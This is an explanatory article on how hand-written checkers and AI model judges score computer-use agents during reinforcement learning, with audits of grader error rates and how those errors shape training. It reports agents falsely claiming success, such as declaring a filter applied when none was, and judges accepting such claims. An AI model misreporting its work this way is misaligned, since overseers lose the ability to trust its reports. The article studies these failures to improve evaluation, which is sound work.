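# Learned and automatic rewards for training GUI agents: how graders err and what the errors do to reinforcement learning

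## Training agents that operate software, and where the reward comes from

A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI model that carries out instructions by operating software through its graphical user interface, meaning its windows, menus and buttons. The model receives screenshots and outputs clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Developers at first trained such models mainly by imitation, on recordings of people or stronger models at work. They now often add reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks on its own, a grader scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour in well-scored attempts more likely. The grader may be a short script or another AI model. Both kinds make mistakes, and the training algorithm treats a mistaken score the same way as a correct one.

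The best agents now handle most short desktop tasks. On XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications, the top score in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) is 90.2%. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI. Claude Opus 5 leads the table on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, completing 44.3% of the tasks in full and scoring 77.7% with partial credit. On the offline part of a revised version, OSWorld 2.1, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% with partial credit, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The two Opus scores imply that its unfinished attempts earned about 60% of the available credit on average, yet a grader that rewards only finished tasks would give them all zero.

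### One task from instruction to reward

Suppose a user asks the agent to switch a spreadsheet to landscape pages and export it to the desktop as budget.pdf. The agent receives this instruction and a screenshot of the open spreadsheet. It writes a few lines of reasoning and then an action, such as a left click on the Format menu. The surrounding software executes the click and sends the agent a new screenshot, which shows the menu open. Over the next ten or so turns, the agent opens the page settings, selects landscape, confirms, finds the export command, types the file name, picks the folder and saves. Finally, it declares the task finished.

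GUI agents use a small set of actions. The agent that Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained on OSWorld in *ARPO* could click with either mouse button, scroll, type text, press key combinations, wait, ask a human for help, or end the run by declaring success or failure. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its screenshots, actions and written reasoning.

The agent sees only the screen, and a screenshot of a closing dialog box does not show whether the exported file has landscape pages. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action changes a hidden state that the agent observes only partly. In its system, a run ends when the agent calls "done", when it runs out of steps, or when the environment fails, and success is assessed only afterwards.

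In the spreadsheet example, a grader might look on the desktop for budget.pdf and test whether its pages are wider than they are tall. If so, the run earns a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. This single number for the whole trajectory is called an outcome reward. An agent that set the orientation correctly but saved to the wrong folder gets the same 0 as one that never found the page settings. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes checks made only at the end of a run for this reason, since they score a failure at the first subgoal the same as a failure at the ninth. Tasks in its benchmark have 9.2 subgoals on average, each of which depends on the ones before it.

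### How a reward changes the agent

At every turn the agent's policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible action a given the history h so far. Policy-gradient methods adjust the model's parameters θ so that the expected reward R rises. The basic formula is

∇E[R] = E[ Σₜ (R − b) · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make action aₜ more likely in situation hₜ. The factor in front of it, R − b, is called the advantage and sets the sign and size of the move. The baseline b is the reward one would have expected anyway, so the update makes actions more likely if their run's reward was above b and less likely if it was below.

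Subtracting a baseline does not change the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all actions sum to one, so the ∇ log π terms average to zero, and multiplying them by a constant leaves that average at zero. The baseline reduces noise and lets the policy learn from failed runs, which would contribute nothing to the update if rewards were 0 and 1 and there were no baseline. The formula uses the reward R regardless of why the grader assigned it.

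Methods differ mainly in where b comes from. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), it comes from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict a run's final reward from the history so far. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how ByteDance's Seed team trained its agent this way. The team first trained only the value model, on runs from a frozen policy, until its predictions settled. Because the prediction changes during a run, PPO can treat actions within the same run differently. Suppose the value model predicts 0.3 at the start of the spreadsheet task and 0.8 once the page is in landscape, but the agent then saves to the wrong folder and gets 0. If each action is scored by how much it changes the expected reward, the landscape step gets +0.5 and the bad save gets −0.8.

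A parameter λ sets how much weight such local changes carry relative to the final reward. In UI-TARS-2, λ equals 1 − 1/(0.05·l) for a sequence of l tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so an action's advantage depends mostly on the next twentieth of the sequence. Earlier actions then get their credit through the value model's predictions. But the value model learns from the same graded runs, so a grader's mistakes affect both the baseline and the reward.

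Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) dispenses with the value model. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

A = (r − mean) / std

where r is one run's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Lu and colleagues used eight attempts per task. If two of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other outcomes give other weights:

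| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Std | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The rarer a success is, the more strongly the algorithm reinforces it. PPO and GRPO also limit how far one batch of runs can move the policy. With the bounds Lu and colleagues chose, a token in a good run is no longer reinforced once its probability reaches 1.3 times its old value, and a token in a bad run is no longer penalized once its probability falls below 0.8 times its old value.

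Yang and colleagues use a multi-turn form of GRPO that assigns a run's single advantage to every token the agent wrote during it. The agent that chose landscape correctly but saved to the wrong folder therefore receives −0.58 on both actions, and a successful run with a pointless detour through the Help menu receives +1.73 on the detour. The method still works because useful actions appear more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so their advantages add up to a positive total over many groups. As runs grow longer, it takes more averaging to separate the useful actions from the rest. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports an average of over 250 steps per run, compared with fewer than 30 for the original benchmark.

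When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are all equal, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. This is common on hard tasks. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two groups out of three. To deal with this, Lu and colleagues kept only the 128 OSWorld tasks that their starting model, UI-Tars-1.5, solved at least once in sixteen tries. They also stored successful runs and swapped one into any group that had failed entirely. Plain GRPO raised the model's OSWorld score from 23.5% to 26.0%, and adding the stored successes raised it to 29.9%.

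### What does the grading

A hand-written checker is a script that tests the application's state or the agent's answer against a fixed rule. Lu and colleagues took their rewards from the scripts that come with OSWorld and added a penalty of −1 for output the software could not parse as an action. For browser games, the UI-TARS-2 team wrote scripts that read the score or level directly from the running game.

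Such scripts need access to the state, and somebody has to write the rule. On a live shopping site the trainer can seldom inspect the shop's database, and many tasks ("find a well-reviewed tent under $200") have no single right answer. In these cases trainers use a model judge, a language or vision-language model that reads the trajectory and gives a verdict. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge and gave it the instruction, the agent's final response, recent screenshots and the history of actions. A typical training run needed 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545, so they trained a smaller judge of their own. ByteDance's team had UI-TARS-2 itself score open-ended web tasks from the full text history and the last five screenshots. For questions with a known answer, they had a language model compare the agent's answer with the reference.

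Checkers and judges usually deliver an outcome reward. A step reward applies to an individual action instead, and a model that produces one is a process reward model. With step rewards, the correct landscape click could earn credit even in a run that ended badly. But someone must decide whether each action counts as progress, which takes considerable labour. Wang and colleagues report that the 67,264 human labels they collected for evaluation on their 305 tasks took more than 5,000 person-hours.

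A grader can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failed run that the grader accepts as a success. A false negative is a successful run that the grader rejects. For example, a script might compare budget.pdf with a reference file and reject it because the margins differ, even though the user never mentioned margins.

Lu and colleagues describe a false positive in OSWorld evaluations. Some of the benchmark's tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to declare failure. Earlier researchers had replaced an agent's last action with this declaration whenever it ran out of steps, so agents received credit for impossible tasks even if they had not recognised them as impossible. When Lu and colleagues disallowed the substitution, UI-Tars-1.5's score fell from 23.5% to 18.2%.

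Either kind of error can determine what the agent learns from a whole group of attempts. If all eight attempts in a group fail but the grader wrongly accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the algorithm reinforces every action in it, when the group should have had no effect. If only one of the eight succeeds and the grader wrongly rejects it, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the success. How these errors add up over many groups depends on their rates and on whether the agent can learn to cause them.

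### From automatic evaluation to live training

Researchers in this field first used model judges to evaluate agents. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024), Jiayi Pan and colleagues had models judge the runs of web and phone agents, then used the verdicts to improve those agents. Later that year, *DigiRL*, by Hao Bai, Yifei Zhou and colleagues, used a model's verdict as the reward for training an Android phone agent with reinforcement learning. *WebRL*, by Zehan Qi, Xiao Liu and colleagues, also from 2024, used reinforcement learning to train web agents, with rewards from a judge trained for the purpose. Its agent read web pages as text, on copies of websites that the researchers hosted themselves.

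Copies of this kind are convenient because they stay the same and a script can inspect them. Most reinforcement learning for web agents stayed in such simulated or self-hosted environments, as Yang and colleagues note, though a few projects trained on live sites. In 2025 Lu and colleagues ran GRPO on 256 virtual desktops in parallel, and ByteDance's team trained UI-TARS-2 using both scripts and model verdicts. *OpenWebRL* followed in June 2026 with training on live websites. Its four-billion-parameter model, trained with 412 demonstrations and about 2,200 practice tasks, reached 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real sites. Commercial developers are moving towards specialised office work. In *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026), OpenAI describes turning the workflows of a contract-software company into tasks for training and evaluating its models.

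## Hand-written success checkers and their errors

Benchmark scores and training rewards for GUI agents have long come mainly from hand-written checkers. A typical one grades an OSWorld task that asks the agent to change the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. Before the attempt, a controller program restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from a saved image, copies the document onto it and opens it in a word processor. When the run ends, a function known as a getter fetches the saved document, and a second function, the metric, compares it with a reference copy in which the author has already made the change. In simplified form:

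saved = paragraphs of the agent's document
expected = paragraphs of the reference copy
reward = 1 if text and line spacing match in every paragraph, otherwise 0

Comparing an agent's document with a single reference copy takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same file, but it can reject correct work. In one OSWorld task, the agent must double-space two paragraphs separated by an empty line, which word processors store as a paragraph. An agent that selects both paragraphs with one drag also double-spaces the empty line, while an agent that formats them one at a time leaves it unchanged. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by the benchmark's maintainers at XLANG Lab, concludes that both results are correct, but a checker with a single reference copy rejects one of them.

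### How a rule goes wrong

The same difficulty arises wherever an instruction leaves a detail unspecified. An OSWorld instruction to join two CSV files did not say whether to keep the second file's header row. Two different spreadsheet formulas can fill a column with the same values. The authors also did not foresee some valid results. They had marked one request to change the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible because the built-in options were insufficient, but an extension can do it.

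Checkers that compare text can also reject a correct answer because of its wording. In one task from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the checker requires the exact string "Acadia National Park" and fails an agent that gives the name in a full sentence.

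A checker has to read the application's state before it can compare anything. *SEEKJUDGE* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every application stores its state differently, so each needs its own parser, which a new version of the application can break. OSWorld's checkers broke when Chrome changed the addresses of its settings pages and when websites rewrote the HTML that the checkers searched. A parser that no longer finds the value it needs will usually cause a failure verdict, whatever the agent did.

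The stored answer can also go out of date while the software stays the same. Wan and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for the name of a company's chief executive. Once the company appoints a new one, the checker rejects the right name and accepts the old one, so one outdated answer causes both false negatives and false positives. Other tasks become impossible to complete. One in OSWorld relied on a CSV export that speedtest.net later removed, and booking tasks failed when their dates or venues became unavailable.

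Some instructions are impossible to grade adequately with a hand-written rule. Wan and colleagues give the extreme example of a request to draw a picture, which has an unlimited number of acceptable results. OSWorld had a milder version of this problem in tasks that asked for a purple, red or green background without specifying the shade. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *OSReward* that many tasks in real use have no checkable outcome, and that checkers cannot grade old recordings of runs because no live environment remains to inspect.

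Most of these faults make the checker reject good work, but a rule that tests too little can make it accept bad work. If the line-spacing checker looked only at the first two paragraphs, an agent that double-spaced the entire document would pass. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that prescribe a method, such as building an object with a particular workbench in a design program. A checker that examines only the finished object would accept one made with a different workbench.

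### The repair of OSWorld

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld's tasks before the first release in April 2024, and hundreds more on maintenance. Companies and other users still reported about 300 problems. A team of roughly ten people worked on them for about two months and released the result, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. The lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined". Some developers now have models write the checks, which saves labour, but the checks still need to be tested.

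The team mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. When a task had several valid results, it added reference solutions and gave full marks for matching any of them. For some web tasks, it checked a page's URL instead of searching its HTML. It also made many comparisons more tolerant. The PDF comparison now allows for differences in margins and formatting, spreadsheet checks ignore a dollar sign that does not affect the content, and colour checks accept a range of shades. The Word comparison now returns a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail.

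Loosening a checker to accept more correct results may also make it accept more incorrect ones. For example, a PDF check that allows for margin differences could pass an agent that was asked to adjust the margins and did nothing. Dong and colleagues recommend testing each checker on wrong results as well as right ones.

Longer tasks make the rules harder to get right. *OSWorld 2.0* grades each task against many weighted checkpoints and counts it as fully complete only if all of them pass. If a task had 20 checkpoints and each independently failed correct work 1% of the time, about 18% of flawless runs would not count as fully complete. Partial credit reduces the harm, because a run that fails one checkpoint by mistake still earns credit for the others.

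### How often the verdicts are wrong

A year after the repair, Dong and colleagues audited 150 public runs that checkers had scored as failures, 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four web benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet separately reviewed every run, including its screenshots. The models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure on 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and a sample of 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' verdicts or each other's. The human reviews settled the labels for these 104 runs, with a majority vote where the groups differed. The other 46 kept the label the models had agreed on.

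| Benchmark | What the checker reads | Failures audited | Successes rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address, page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in the business platform ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
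| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had succeeded and the checker rejected its work. In one of these, a WebArena agent had correctly listed the five posts among a forum's top ten that recommended a single book. In the other seven cases (4.7%), the task was broken. The figures for individual benchmarks are much less certain. For a benchmark with five wrong verdicts out of 23, the data are compatible with a true error rate between about 10% and 42%.

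The total also depends on the reviewer. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, Claude Sonnet marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one of the human groups marked 20.2%. An audit that relies on text logs alone could miss many of the errors. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10.

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) did a larger review of one benchmark, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They ran GPT-5.5 in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on the procedure. Human reviewers then checked the failures and overturned a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met every requirement. They overturned 9 to 14 verdicts per setting, 47 in all. That is 10% of the 468 failure verdicts, close to the rate of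 wrongful rejection in the five-benchmark audit, and 20% of the corrected total of 239 successes.

These errors can also change a comparison between two settings. Without the written guidance, the checker's count of successes fell from 49 to 43 when the limit was raised from 15 to 25 steps. An experimenter who trusted the checker would have concluded that extra steps do harm, but the corrected count fell only from 58 to 57.

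Both audits examined only failure verdicts, so neither can reveal a false positive. To estimate both kinds of error, Lù and colleagues collected labels for accepted runs as well as rejected ones. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, covering the web benchmarks in the table and WorkArena++, a harder version of WorkArena. Measured against these labels, the checkers had a precision of 83.8%, meaning that about one accepted run in six had failed. Their recall was 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the successful runs. The experts' labels are also imperfect, since two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time on a subset labelled twice.

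The 44% from Lù and colleagues is the share of successful runs that were rejected, whereas Dong and colleagues' 10.7% is the share of failure verdicts that were wrong. If 25 of 100 runs succeed, a checker with the precision and recall that Lù and colleagues measured would accept 14 of the successes and about 3 of the failures. It would reject the other 83 runs, 11 of them successes. It would therefore reject 44% of the successes, but only 13% of its failure verdicts would be wrong. It would also accept only about 4% of the 75 failures. In this example, a successful run is roughly ten times as likely to get the wrong verdict as a failed one.

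Precision varied widely between benchmarks. It was 100% on WorkArena, whose checkers read specific database fields, 79% on WebArena, and 25% on AssistantBench, though the last figure is rough because it comes from only 33 tasks. Checkers that read structured records still undercounted successes on the multi-step tasks of WorkArena++, where they gave GPT-4o a success rate of 4.6% and the experts gave it 18.4%.

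The errors also affected some agents more than others. On WebArena, the checkers scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), while the experts scored GPT-4o higher (42.3% to 33.3%). If the checkers had wrongly rejected the same share of each agent's successes, the order would not have changed. Differences in habits, such as how an agent phrases its answers, could produce this reversal, and reinforcement learning changes such habits. The runs came from models of 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not carry over to stronger agents, which succeed more often but may also find more solutions that the checkers don't list.

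### When checkers and model judges disagree

Comparing a checker with a model judge takes less human labour, because people need to review only the runs on which the two disagree. Wan and colleagues, who also trained agents under both kinds of reward, had OpenAI's Codex judge about 1,000 runs that checkers had already labelled. Codex and the checkers disagreed on 71. A person who reviewed these without knowing which grader gave which verdict agreed with Codex on 48 and with the checkers on 23.

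If that person was right each time, the judge was more accurate on this set by 25 runs, or about 2.5 percentage points. The runs on which the graders agreed don't affect that difference, because both were right or both were wrong. But the re-check misses errors that both graders made, so the 48 checker errors it found are a minimum. Unlike an audit of failures, this design can reveal a checker's false positives, if the judge marks those runs as failures.

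Sun and colleagues found much more disagreement. In their pilot study, even the best judges disagreed with the benchmarks' checkers on about a quarter of desktop verdicts. In a larger comparison, the best judges came close to 90% agreement on phone tasks and within about six points of that on web tasks, but agreement was much lower on desktop tasks. In 88% of the disagreements pooled from eight judges on OSWorld, the judge accepted a run that the checker rejected.

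Sun and colleagues attribute the desktop gap to lenient judges, and their separate tests against human labels do show leniency. But checkers that reject valid work would produce the same pattern, and the audit of OSWorld-Verified found eight such rejections among 57 failures. Sun and colleagues accept that the checkers are imperfect and that the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the agreement figures. Only human labels for the disputed runs could show how much of the gap comes from lenient judges and how much from checker errors.

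### Failures of the environment

Some runs fail because the website or virtual machine malfunctions. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, AssistantBench agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. One OSWorld task required showing the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. XLANG Lab found sites that refused connections from certain addresses or countries. It also warns that eight OSWorld tasks depend on Google Drive and may fail during setup because of network problems, and it allows evaluators to leave them out.

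Timing causes failures that are harder to notice. In one OSWorld task, the agent must paste a picture at the cursor's position in a document. The setup script presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line, which works only if LibreOffice has finished loading. On newly started cloud machines, this could take a minute. A script that did not wait would leave the cursor in the wrong place, so the agent would start from a state the checker was not written to handle. The repair team made the setup wait until the file was open.

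In GRPO training, a task that is broken every time mostly wastes computing power, since a group whose rewards are all zero has no effect. An intermittent fault does more damage. Suppose eight attempts would all succeed, but the website blocks two of them. The average reward is then 0.75, so the six completed runs get an advantage of +0.58 each and the two blocked runs get −1.73 each. The algorithm makes every action in the blocked runs less likely, although the agent did nothing wrong.

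Yang and colleagues trained on live websites and built a browser environment to limit this noise. It retries failed page loads, handles timeouts and records the cause of each failure in a structured form, which distinguishes website failures from the agent's mistakes. Their training procedure also discards every group with identical rewards, which removes tasks that a site blocks on all attempts. This filter would not remove the mixed group in the example above. The trainer would have to use the recorded causes to drop the two blocked runs, which would leave six equal rewards and no update.

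For their main evaluations, Yang and colleagues paid for a browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. They also report success rates that exclude tasks cut short by blocked pages or lost connections.

Deciding which failures to excuse can be hard. Sun and colleagues discarded runs with persistent bot blocks, network failures or frozen screens before labelling the rest for their benchmark. They instruct model judges to mark a remaining run as a failure if a login wall, CAPTCHA or paywall persistently stops the agent, even if the agent behaved sensibly. As a training reward, this rule would penalize agents for bad luck, but it would also favour agents that found the same information on another site. Excluding all blocked runs would remove both the penalty and that incentive.

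## Model judges and the errors they make

A model judge receives a prompt containing the user's instruction, some record of the run and rules for deciding. It outputs a verdict, usually after a few sentences of reasoning. Unlike a checker, it has to infer the outcome from the record. In the spreadsheet example, to determine whether budget.pdf has landscape pages, the judge must find the step where the agent chose that setting or rely on the agent's statement that it did.

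### What the judge reads

Judge designs differ mainly in how much of the record the model receives. The simplest uses only the final screen and the agent's actions. Jiayi Pan and colleagues tried two forms of this design in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024). In one, GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received the screenshot directly. In the other, a smaller vision model first described the screenshot in words, and a language model reasoned from the description. The second form works with text-only models, but the judge has no access to anything the description omits.

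*WebVoyager* (2024), by Hongliang He and colleagues, tested how much earlier screenshots help a model judge. GPT-4V received the task, the agent's answer and a varying number of screenshots. Its verdicts on 300 tasks matched human labels 75.3% of the time with the last screenshot alone, 81.3% with the last three and 85.3% with all of them.

Those runs had at most 15 steps. Operator, a web agent that OpenAI released in 2025, often produced more than 100 screenshots per run. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that both designs agreed less with human labels as Operator's runs grew longer. They attribute this to the first design missing intermediate steps and the second including too many images.

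WebJudge, built by Xue and colleagues, selects the screenshots relevant to a task. A model first lists the task's key points, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and the software keeps those that reach a threshold. Finally, the model uses the key points, the selected screenshots and the action history to decide whether the run succeeded. It does not receive the agent's final answer, because Xue and colleagues found that these answers often contained false claims, which led the *WebVoyager* judge to accept failed runs.

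They compared the three designs on runs by six web agents, with either GPT-4o or OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini as the judge:

| Design | Other input | Agreement with humans, GPT-4o | Agreement with humans, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | Actions | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| All screenshots | Final answer | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Selected screenshots | Actions | 83.6% | 85.7% |

The all-screenshot figures exclude one agent that gives no final answer. Selecting screenshots takes a model call for each one, which makes long runs expensive to judge. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a seven-billion-parameter model to select them. This left two calls to a larger model per run and raised agreement to 87.0%.

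In training, judges are commonly given the last few screenshots and the text of the whole run, as in ByteDance's UI-TARS-2. ByteDance's team also trained its judge specifically for judging, using labelled data and reinforcement learning. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* gives the judge's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) as 83.8 on 300 labelled runs, but its false positive rate was still relatively high.

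UI-TARS-2 judged its own runs, so it might also have favoured them. In *WebVoyager*, three models each judged three agents, one built on each model, and every judge gave the highest success rate to the agent built on itself. Claude 3 Opus scored its own agent at 61.6% and the others at about 55%, while the other two judges ranked that agent last. Xue and colleagues expect less of this bias when the judge reads mainly screenshots, which no model wrote. That argument applies only partly to UI-TARS-2, whose judge also reads everything the agent wrote.

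### A test of 27 judges

To measure judges against human labels, Sun and colleagues collected new runs on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. The agents came from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families, and their runs lasted up to 100 steps. Three people labelled each run independently, and all three agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs. Two senior reviewers decided the remaining labels together, and the review removed 109 runs with quality problems. The resulting benchmark, OSReward, has 1,019 runs, 440 successful and 579 failed.

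The labels count a run as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without obtaining or confirming it in the environment. The judges' prompt contains the same rule. Each of the 27 judges received the last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions from every step.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, just under the 90% that Sun and colleagues call a common working threshold for training. Stronger models have come out since. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K2.5, scored 85.9%.

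Sun and colleagues also selected a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human labellers had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 69.7% on these, and the average judge to 52%. The selection makes the hard set unrepresentative of an ordinary batch of runs, but it exposes differences that the full set conceals. Here are eight of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Accuracy, hard set | Successes rejected, hard set | Failures accepted, hard set |
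|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 8.9% | 11.1% | 69.7% | 30.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 8.2% | 12.2% | 67.3% | 33.7% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 57.0% | 14.0% | 55.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 19.1% | 12.8% | 59.5% | 52.3% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 27.0% | 7.8% | 63.0% | 69.8% | 22.7% |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 83.3% | 1.5% | 27.9% | 45.5% | 3.9% | 75.7% |
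| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 3.2% | 31.0% | 39.4% | 9.3% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 0.2% | 53.7% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 98.5% |

About 70% of the hard runs are failures, so a grader that rejected every run would match Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy. However, it would reject all the successful runs, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 70% of them.

### Unfinished tasks that pass

On the full set, 23 of the 27 judges showed a leniency bias, meaning they accepted failures more often than they rejected successes. On average, a judge accepted 23% of the failures and rejected 7% of the successes.

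Sun and colleagues had a strong model sort the judges' wrong verdicts by type, and people checked the results. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. Less often, it accepted a run in which the agent had acted on the wrong target, or in which something had gone wrong midway that the final screens didn't show. When judges wrongly rejected a success, it was usually because the agent had taken an unexpected route or made detours, or because the final state showed no visible confirmation.

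In this breakdown, which Sun and colleagues show for seven judges, over-acceptances outnumber over-rejections three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. Their published rates for all 27 judges imply a ratio of more than four to one. They also write that accepting incomplete tasks is every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. Their figures for GPT-5.2 contradict this. It wrongly rejected about 119 runs and wrongly accepted about 45, so accepting incomplete tasks can account for at most 27% of its errors.

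On the hard set, judges were worst at catching failures in which the agent had misread the screen or clicked in the wrong place. They were better at catching failures caused by a bad plan, since the plan is visible in the text. Windows was the hardest platform and Android the easiest.

Run length also affects how well judges agree with checkers. When Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's checkers, agreement fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps, and the apparent false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. They explain that the last five screenshots cannot confirm that a long task was completed. Some of these disagreements may be checker errors, as the audits of OSWorld suggest, but the explanation is plausible because a file edited in step 10 of 60 is unlikely to be on screen at the end.

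### The influence of the agent's own account

Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time to see which parts affected the verdicts.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two, instead of the last five | Less than half a point | 5–7% |
| No reasoning text | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No reasoning or action text | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
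| Same input, judged again with random sampling | Little change | 6–9% |

Altering the screenshots changed no more verdicts than running the same judge again, while removing the text changed far more. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen moved each judge's accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's own account than on the screen, and that a confident closing claim can therefore mislead them.

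The two columns also show how often the text misled the judges. With only two possible verdicts, every changed verdict either corrects an error or creates one. If 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 points, about 15% went from right to wrong and almost 8% from wrong to right. When only the agent's reasoning was removed, the figures are 6.7% and 4.9%, so the removal corrected nearly three verdicts for every four it made wrong, although some of these changes are random.

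This experiment shows that judges depend on the text, but that does not always mean they trust it too readily. The action log records what the agent typed and clicked, much of which cannot be seen in the last five screenshots. On websites, where the agent's typing shows much of its intent, the loss in performance from removing the text was several times the average.

Lù and colleagues provide further evidence that model judges are gullible. They gave GPT-4o mini the agent's reasoning and actions, with or without a view of the final page. With a screenshot, the judge had a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 78.3%. With no view of the page, it had no independent way to check what the agent wrote about it, yet its precision was still 60.7% and its recall 73.9%.

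In one of their examples, an agent failed several times to filter a list by an ID, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the run, although no filter was active. In another, an agent opened the second product in the first row of a page after describing it as the one in the second row, and the judge accepted that description.

A judge can also make this kind of error when the agent's report is true. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and reported that it had found it, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

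The dependence on text may also explain why extra screenshots helped in the *WebVoyager* test but not in OSReward. The WebVoyager judge received no action history, so earlier screenshots were its only evidence of the agent's earlier steps, while the OSReward judges could read about those steps.

Withholding the text creates other problems. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent, tested judges on 272 desktop runs from OSWorld, with human labels. Under one of its prompts, the judge had to work out the agent's actions from successive screenshots. The team analysed 53 errors that GLM-4.5V, its best judge, made under this prompt:

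| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 19 | The judge recognized that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, then argued itself out of that conclusion |
| Misread screen | 16 | The agent left the last few characters of a line without strike-through, and the judge did not notice |
| Misread action | 9 | The agent clicked OK, and the judge thought it had not confirmed |
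| Missing knowledge of the software | 8 | The agent magnified the whole screen instead of enlarging the text, and the judge accepted this |
| Result not visible | 1 | The agent compressed an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size |

According to the team, marking the position of each click on the screenshots greatly reduces misread actions. Removing these marks did no harm in OSReward, where the judges could read the actions as text. Reading the record more accurately would not help in the file-size example, but a one-line script could check the size.

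### Paying for a better verdict

When 6–9% of a judge's verdicts change from one run to the next, the average score on a benchmark stays about the same because the changes nearly cancel. They matter more in training, which uses each verdict separately.

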